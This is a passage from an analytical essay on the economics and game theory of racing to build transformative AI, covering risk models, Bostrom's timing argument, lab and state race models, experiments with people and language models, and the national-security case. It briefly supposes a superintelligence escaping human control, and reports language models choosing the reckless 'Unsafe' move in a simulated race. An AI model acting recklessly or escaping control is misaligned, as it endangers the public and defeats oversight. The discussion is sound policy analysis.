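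The 0.1% a year is a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established. Speed does not reduce transition risk. If reaching safety takes 100 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 9.5% whether they take a century or a decade. The total is higher if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, the accumulated hazard doubles even though the time is halved, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 18%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk in such a case, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper. The growth rate that minimises total risk is then finite, though still above zero if there is any state risk. They think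 this rate "may easily be high", according to the abstract of a later version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

The 2024 paper's result depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI labs. First, the acceleration is "sector-neutral", so safety technology speeds up along with everything else, whereas a race may speed up AI capabilities without speeding up safety as much. Second, the risk falls because a government or planner responds well to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that the result would reverse if policy were bad enough or if speed itself added enough to the danger. Most people who worry about the race think that transformative AI is a transition risk and that policy is failing, and the argument is weakest under those conditions.

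### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist matter. He gave nearly the opposite advice in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted everyone who might ever live. The paper argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses a vast amount of value. Yet it concluded that utilitarians should make technology as safe as possible instead of as fast as possible, because the resources would last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction loses everything. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

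In the notation used for labs A and B, the two papers differ on $L$, the loss in a catastrophe. If only people alive today count, $L$ is about 40 more years of life per person, plus whatever the technology would have added. Including future people makes $L$ so large that $hL$ outweighs almost any number of years saved.

Even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes the advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on how long to wait before launch. One reader recalculated the paper's waiting times for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

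In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people want, as well as future generations. Many living people care whether humanity continues, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss. He sees Bostrom's disclaimers as a way of promoting a reckless conclusion without having to defend it, and fears that people with the power to act on it, such as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, will take it as encouragement.

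Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion below his paper. He did not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it deserves some weight among others and that its implications are worth working out. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in later ages. Wanting one's children to live is a reason for delay, but he expected this to be roughly cancelled out by wanting one's parents to live, which is a reason for haste. On consent, he replied that a doctor can work out the odds of surgery even though the patient makes the decision. He granted that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. This is a large concession, because Häggström and others say most people have that wish.

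Another reader noticed that the 97% limit would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant a 97% risk to be "acceptable". Jones's planner also treats the death of a tenth of humanity as no better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, though Jones notes that many people would want to be more cautious about the risk of extinction.

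The life-expectancy argument also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years instead of 1,400, and the 97% limit would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred did, the limit would fall to 25%. Everyone else would bear the risk of the launch and gain no extra years. The value of speed, whether measured in lives or money, therefore depends on who captures the benefit.

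### Earlier arrival and racing

The 97% limit compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Racing offers a much smaller benefit, because someone would probably build the technology anyway. If racing brought it forward by three months, it could save at most the roughly 15.5 million people who die in that time, or 0.2% of the world's population. People now alive would therefore be worse off on average if racing added more than about 0.2 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. If racing brought it forward by a year, the limit would be about 0.75 points. Whether racing adds that much danger depends on how rivals react to each other, and none of these models includes rivals.

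A race also makes it harder to follow Bostrom's advice to reach capability quickly and then pause. It speeds up the first step, but a lab with a competitor three months behind can't pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead, unless the competitor pauses too.

Labs that capture little of the technology's value may still hurry too much. In the patent race described earlier, they hurry too little only if the technology is worth more than $(a+r)/r$ times the prize, where $a$ measures how close the rivals are and $r$ is the interest rate. Nordhaus's 2.2% makes the technology worth about 45 times the prize. At 5% interest, and ignoring danger, labs then move too slowly if the next one would arrive more than about five and a half months later, and too fast if it would arrive sooner. By Bostrom's estimate of a lead of a few months, today's labs are near that threshold and probably moving too fast.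 A winner that kept 7% of the value would have too strong an incentive to hurry even if its rival were a year behind.

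## The view that racing destroys value because the danger is shared

When lab A hurried, it created an expected loss of 100 and bore only 4 of it. People who think racing destroys value believe real labs face a similar calculation with much larger numbers. Bostrom and Jones asked how much danger a single planner who counts everyone's losses should accept, but a racing lab counts only its own losses and also has to guess what its rivals will do.

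### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance is 30%.

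Surprisingly, teams in the model become more dangerous when they know more. Suppose two teams think losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any skill levels, even its own, a team that cuts safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of winning safely falls to slightly under 50%. Both teams therefore keep full safety, and there is no danger.

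If each team knows its own skill but not its rival's, weak teams cut safety to stay in contention, and a team's best choice is a safety level of half its skill. The winner's skill averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the chance of disaster is 33%. If both skill levels are public, the weaker team cuts its safety to zero, and the stronger one can keep only as much as its lead allows, which is almost nothing in a close race. The chance of disaster rises to 42%.

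More teams and more hostility also add danger. Four teams that know nothing about any team's skill would each choose a safety level of only 0.5. They would choose full safety if each thought a rival's safe success was half as good as its own.

### Whether more firms make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total over more firms shifts more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

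The raffle described earlier helps explain why. A firm with no rivals is sure to be first however slowly it works. In an equal race between two firms, a firm that raises its speed by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.5%. With ten firms, the same 1% raises the chance by about 0.9%, because rivals account for nearly all of the total speed. Extra speed therefore raises a firm's chance proportionally more in a crowded race, and each firm moves resources from safety to speed.

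Past a critical market size, firms race even though the expected payoff from winning is negative. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 300 whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. The winner's expected payoff is 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that loses the race, or never enters it, expects −90. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than have another firm win. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said of such firms that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

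Extra resources always speed up AGI's arrival, but they make it safer below the same cutoff and more dangerous above it. Presumably this is because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to protect that gain, while one that races only because others do will put most of any new money into speed.

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier found almost the opposite about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a technology more competitive, but the least restricted technology in use determines the danger for everyone. A lone developer would be fairly careful, while recklessness is greatest with two developers and declines as more join. When the prize is small relative to the catastrophe, the incentive to be reckless is proportional to $(n-1)/n^2$,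 where $n$ is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. These values match what each racer spent in the raffle, because in both cases one player's extra effort seldom changes who wins when there are many players.

The two results differ largely because safety in the 2026 model uses resources that could have gone toward speed, while restrictions in Polborn's 2025 model use none directly. Labs do need chips and engineers for safety research, so the later model seems more realistic, and its result counts against the hope that many competing labs will keep each other careful.

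### A danger too large to deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, pushes the logic furthest, with two states that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$. With probability $q$ the AGI is safe, and the leader gets its whole value $V$ while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them $D$. Their expected payoffs are

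$$\text{leader} = qV - (1-q)D - I$$

$$\text{follower} = -(1-q)D$$

With $V$ at 100, $q$ at 70%, $D$ at 300 and $I$ at 10, the leader expects −30 and the follower −90, so each state wants to lead. Both figures include the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever $qV$ exceeds $I$, or $V$ is above about 14, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only if $V$ is above 143. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If $D$ doubles to 600, the top of the range rises to 271 and the bottom stays at 14. In this model, a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any of them.

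Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war. It therefore compares the payoff from striking with about zero instead of −90, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

Tan's result depends on the follower's line, in which the other state is certain to deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −30. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state has to treat its rival's acceleration as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, instead model the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a state can't treat its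 rival's behaviour as given.

The size of the disaster matters a great deal if a state thinks its rival might also wait. If both wait, both get zero. With the numbers above, waiting is better than racing if the chance that the rival waits is more than two thirds. If the loss from the disaster is 3,000 instead of 300, the leader expects −840 and the follower −900, and a 7% chance is enough.

### Knowing when to stop

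*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Each firm advances its technology at a steady pace until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and a disaster ends all profits for both. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

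A firm deciding whether to take another short step compares the percentage by which the step would raise all its future profits with the chance that the step would destroy them. If the step would add 3% at a 2% risk, for example, the firm should take it. It should stop once the percentage gain is no larger than the risk.

A firm's gain from better technology depends on how far its rival has progressed. In one of their examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year, and a firm that gets ahead also takes customers from its rival. When the firms are level, taking customers adds another 50% a year, for a total of 80%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year, so after $t$ years of progress it is $0.2e^{0.4t}$. It reaches 80% after about 3.5 years, and the firms go no further than this. At that point a firm can stop without fear of its rival pulling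 ahead, because the rival will see it stop, make the same calculation and stop too.

The lower bound comes from a firm whose rival has made no progress. This firm already has most of the customers, so its gain from going further is smaller, at $0.3 + 1/(e^t+1)$, which equals the hazard after about 1.9 years. In a real race the rival may have made some progress, which in this model gives the leading firm more reason to continue, so the leader never stops earlier than that.

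Two firms that could decide together would ignore the 50%, since customers who switch from one to the other add nothing to their joint profit. They would stop when the hazard reached 30%, after about one year. Adding up the hazard over the years before each stopping point gives the chance of disaster:

| | Years of progress | Final hazard | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms decide together | 1.0 | 30% a year | 22% |
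| Lower bound in a race | 1.9 | 43% a year | 44% |
| Upper bound in a race | 3.5 | 80% a year | 78% |

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of the case where one firm is expected to stop first, moderate rivalry like this leads both firms to continue to the upper bound. At an interest rate of 10%, each firm's expected profits are then about 27% lower than if neither had started, whereas stopping together after a year would have made them about 5% higher. The starting hazard is far above most estimates for AI, so the percentages mean little, but the gap between stopping after one year and after 3.5 years comes entirely from business stealing.

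Danger slows these firms, though it does not slow Tan's states. If the hazard started at 40% a year instead of 20%, the upper bound would fall from 3.5 years to 1.7, and the chance of disaster by then would be 63%. If the hazard started at 80%, neither firm would begin.

### When a firm can't see its rival stop

All of this requires each firm to notice immediately when the other stops. If the news takes months, a firm that stops loses customers in the meantime to a rival that is still advancing, and the hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is long enough, both firms may keep advancing forever, even when both would prefer to stop together, in which case a disaster is eventually certain.

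With quicker detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, once it is sure the other has stopped. Because each waits for the other, they can overshoot the upper bound, by an expected distance that shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a race in which each firm would stop at once if the other did, but fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when neither firm is a fanatic. At intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which two sensible firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever. At high trust, they will almost certainly stop.

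Better monitoring can backfire when firms trust each other only moderately. A firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so one that would have stopped immediately may now prefer to wait. Even faster detection removes this problem, because a firm then loses very little by stopping first.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mostly makes the race safer. Armstrong's teams learn how strong a rival is, so a weak team knows it must cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and if it has, they know they can stop too. A monitoring system for real labs would probably reveal some of both kinds of information.

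### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each launch an AI product now, or test it privately and perhaps launch later. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. The firms use similar technology, so each learns something from the other's launch. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market.

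If private testing works well, the two firms learn little from a launch that they couldn't have learned in the laboratory. Their combined earnings would be higher if they waited, but both may launch early to protect their market share. If private testing works badly, someone has to launch for anyone to learn much, and each firm would rather its rival took the risk. Then one firm launches, or neither does, even when their combined earnings would be higher if both launched.

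Choi and colleagues find that the firms tend to launch too early when their product is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, and to hold back too much when the risk is higher. At very high risk neither launches, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. Fear of missing out makes early launches more common, since a firm may launch only because it expects its rival to.

This kind of free-riding works only if firms survive the failure. A competitor can learn what to avoid from a faulty medical chatbot, but if the first failure leaves nobody to learn from it, firms no longer have this reason to hold back.

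### Putting people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more at once. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player further ahead at the end won 100 points. (If they were level, they split the points.)

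A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 90% version, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet people played Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' main prediction. The researchers also expected people who took more risks in a separate test to play Unsafe more often, but those people didn't.

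The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and in another version it wasn't significant ($p = 0.113$). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should check them.

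The design also limits what the results show about shared danger. A player who chose Unsafe risked only their own points. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment offers no comparison with someone developing the technology alone. It supports the idea that one racer's recklessness spreads to another, but it doesn't show that people take more risk when others share the harm.

### The same race with language models

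Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player game with language models in place of people. People had chosen Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano did so in 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Individual people's rates spanned almost the whole range, but most models each stayed within a narrow band. Even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average nearly matched people's, used a different mix of strategies.

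A model's choice of Safe may not come from weighing the risks. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a round changes the score and 17% about expected payoffs. Newer and larger models, which the test did not cover, may do better.

They also ran races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. With GPT-5-nano, players in last place chose Unsafe 33% of the time, compared with 20% for those in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players more reckless. When the instructions described a company head who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place (63% versus 50%). A lab that used such models to plan its strategy might therefore get advice that depended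 heavily on how it worded the request.

### Does haste add danger?

The models differ in how speed causes harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it draws resources away from safety. In Tan's, it leaves less time for research, and the chance that AGI is safe after $\tau$ years of research is $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, that chance is 71% after five years and 63% after four, so losing the fifth year adds eight percentage points to the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on how far the technology advances. It is as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold, so reaching that threshold more slowly would not prevent the disaster.

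This affects what a slowdown could achieve. A lab that takes the same steps but spends an extra year on safety research is safer, unless the steps themselves are the problem.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that fast development leaves less room for caution and less time for society to adapt. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much danger a month of haste adds. Tan points out that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. This shows that a leading lab closed a safety team during the race, but not whether rivals were the reason or how much the risk changed.

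### Does everyone share it?

In Tan's model, states are much more willing to deploy AGI if a disaster would also harm the follower. If the follower would escape harm, a state should deploy only when AGI is worth more than 143, as in the nuclear case. If both would suffer equally, that threshold falls to 14.

Many AI accidents would mainly hurt the lab that caused them, through lawsuits and lost customers, and its rivals might even profit. Labs therefore have good reason to avoid such accidents. The argument about shared danger applies to disasters so large that they also ruin competitors and the public.

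A lab that bears only part of the harm isn't necessarily reckless, because it also receives only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a firm without rivals has the right incentive when it bears the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. A firm that keeps a fifth of the benefit should bear a fifth of the harm, and bearing half would make it too cautious. In the earlier example, lab A kept about an eighth of the technology's value and bore only 4% of the loss from a catastrophe, so it would be too rash even with no rival. If labs keep as little as the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated, the same 4% would make a lone lab slightly too careful, and any recklessness would have to come from competition.

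### Do the racers believe in it?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both meant it, their labs have already reached the point where each would stop if the others did, and they continue mainly because of distrust and poor monitoring. But neither man was committing to anything, since nobody was offering a pause.

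The least cautious racer may matter more than the average one. In Polborn's model, the player who most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe sets the pace, and everyone else matches it. A player who kept tighter restrictions would lower its chance of winning and make the world no safer, because the danger depends on the least restricted technology.

Racers may also misjudge the risk even when they take it seriously. Polborn recounts that in 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. At first he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. Later he was willing to continue if the odds were below about three in a million, and the calculated odds were slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right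 model. When they calculated the yield of the first hydrogen bomb of its type, they left out an important reaction, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force.

Belief in the danger can even speed up a race. Suppose one of Tan's states thinks its own AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. It then expects going first to lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 30 if a disaster means a loss of 300, and 300 if the loss is 3,000. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to deploy first. Its rival may reason the same way, though they can't both be right about who is safer.

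## The view that what matters is who arrives first

A state may want to reach transformative AI first because it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. The national-security case for speed applies the same reasoning to politics. Its supporters think whoever leads in AI could dominate everyone else, so it matters enormously whether the leader is a democracy or a dictatorship, even if getting the technology a year sooner is worth nothing in itself. For them, unlike labs A and B, the United States and China are not interchangeable.

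The argument holds only if four premises are all true: a lead in AI gives military superiority; the leader can use that superiority, or get its way by threatening to; one winner would be much better for the world than the other; and a country's own effort changes who wins.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument that year. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise both men and quote Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

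Amodei has since repeated the case several times. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) contrasts a world where only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI with one where China has it too. He thought China might pull ahead even from parity, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His company's paper *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends, because tighter limits on Chinese labs would weaken its competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

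Governments have been less explicit. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman noted then that most American policy still aimed at a general technological advantage. Anthropic describes a Trump administration plan that emphasises exporting American AI, and a Chinese plan, the AI+ Initiative, that puts AI to use across the economy. It adds that Chinese military strategists hope "intelligentization" will let their forces catch up with America's and eventually surpass them. Both governments evidently see AI as a source of power, but these policies aim at least as much to use AI widely as to reach superintelligence first. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's 2026 review of the 2024 forecasts, finds that they held up better on computing and energy than on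 politics.

### How much danger the right winner is worth

Suppose that two countries each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first. On a scale where the present world counts as 0, a win for your side is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. Extra effort would raise your side's chance to 70% but add a probability $h$ of catastrophe. For simplicity, assume there is no risk of catastrophe without the extra effort.

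If the rival's win counts as −10, an even chance is worth 0. With the effort, your side expects 7 − 3 = 4 if nothing goes wrong, so the effort is worthwhile as long as

$$4(1-h) - 90h > 0$$

which holds for any $h$ below about 4.3%. The table gives the same limit for other opinions of the rival, and for an effort that raises the chance of winning only to 55%.

| Value of the rival's win | Highest added danger, 50% to 70% | Highest added danger, 50% to 55% |
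|---|---|---|
| 9 (nearly as good as your own) | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 0 (no better than today) | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| −10 | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| −90 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 29% | 9.1% |

Two people who agree about the technology and its dangers can therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred in the risk they should accept, only because they view the rival differently. The acceptable risk also depends on how much the effort improves the odds of arriving first. If the rival matches that effort, the odds return to even and only the extra danger remains.

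Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build. But if losing control means human extinction and the 20% is entirely a risk of domination, anyone who thinks domination is less than half as bad as extinction should want the United States to hold back.

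### Would a lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Aschenbrenner's model for military superiority is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would create a gap of the same size. He expects such a lead to overcome nuclear deterrence also, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

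The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse in full. (If a plan needed a thousand steps to work, and each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed 37% of the time.) A worried defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's. Its nuclear weapons keep it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority has not stopped it from building more.

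In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI would defeat the nuclear deterrent, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. He adds that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

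Fearon's argument about conquest is more convincing than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner lists things that a superintelligence might be able to do, but an attacker would be risking its own cities, so it would need to be confident that they would all work the first time. But Fearon's argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. He expects that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory from countries without nuclear weapons, and disputed land at the edges of countries that have them.

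### What a stronger country could take

Military superiority is economically valuable to a country even if it never fights. Suppose a small country sells its ore for 100 a year, and a much stronger country demands the same ore for 60. The stronger country gains 40 and the small one loses 40, but no more ore is mined. If the low price makes some mines unprofitable, production falls. The stronger country could also demand shares in foreign companies, cancel their patents, or move a border to put the mines on its own side. Each of these transfers existing wealth. A dominant country would also have first pick of anything that nobody owns yet.

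For the leading country, this income is part of the private value of speed. For the world, it adds up to zero at best, even before subtracting what both sides spend on weapons. The national-security case therefore concerns the good of the world only to the extent that it depends on how the winner would behave. A country that races to avoid being robbed has a better justification than one that races to rob others, but its rivals may be unable to tell which motive it has.

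Supporters of an American lead say they want it for defence. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the goal was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and dangerous weapons. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on several matters, including trade. Once China had lost the race, it would have no way to enforce a deal like Aschenbrenner's, so it has good reason to prevent an American lead.

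### Whether the better winner stays better

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that AI would remove that limit, since robotic forces would obey any order and AI could search everyone's messages for disloyalty. A dictatorship might then last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he prefers a democratic winner because he does not know which values are right, and democracies can at least discover and correct their mistakes.

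Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could destroy American democracy. A system that could overpower every foreign army would give the few people in charge of it the same power at home, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require them to build it quickly and in secret. Amodei accepts much of this. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he puts democracies second and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

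This weakens the case for speed without overturning it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that your own side's victory ends in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's. Your side's win is then worth 5 instead of 10, and the most danger worth accepting to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% falls from 4.3% to 3.3%. The two winners would be equivalent only if the chance of tyranny at home were much higher. But haste may raise that chance, because the slow parts of the work include laws and courts that could restrain whoever controls the AI.

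### A longer lead or a faster race

Most of what these writers recommend would increase America's lead without making American labs faster. Amodei thought in 2025 that the supply of chips would decide whether China had powerful AI at the same time as America, so he wanted stricter export controls. Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Aschenbrenner called most urgently for better security, because he thought China could easily steal the key methods or a finished model.

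Their concern about theft and copying is also a reason not to rely on speed. If Chinese labs can copy much of what American labs discover, an American lab that speeds up also speeds up its rivals and does little to change who wins. This is the difference between the two columns of limits in the table above.

They also want the lead so that its holder can slow down. Aschenbrenner expects that with a lead of two months the United States would rush ahead with no margin for safety, while with two years it could spend six months making sure it could control its systems and still be well in front. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, nothing would hold either back. But Aschenbrenner also thinks even a few months might be decisive, and a leader who believes that will be reluctant to give up any of them.

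The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts, and the advocates disagree about that. Aschenbrenner expects someone to gain a permanent lead. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. An article from the Lowy Institute expresses doubt that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

### Two payoff tables

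People often defend racing by calling it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this description is accurate depends on how dangerous the technology is.

As before, each side values its own win at 10, the other's win at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. This time, nobody builds superintelligence if both countries hold back, and each has an even chance of being first if both race. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A country that races alone then expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The same method gives the other payoffs, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

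| 5% danger | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. The payoffs change when the danger is 20%.

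| 20% danger | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Each side still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does better to hold back if its rival does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is stable once each side is confident enough that the other will hold back. With these values, the switch to a trust dilemma comes at a danger of 10%, where 10 times the chance of success equals 90 times the chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the switch would come at 1%.

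The switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because if China is holding back, there is no Chinese victory to fear. Fear of a Chinese victory, the main reason Americans give for racing, instead raises how confident the United States must be that China will hold back. In the table for 20% danger, the United States should hold back if it sees at least a 44% chance that China will too. If it considered a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe, it would need an 80% chance.

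Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma because the premises of the national-security case imply great danger. For one country's AI to overpower every army and every other AI project, it would have to improve extremely fast, or rivals would keep up. Fast improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it, and losing control of something stronger than every army would be a disaster for the country that built it. In their payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will.

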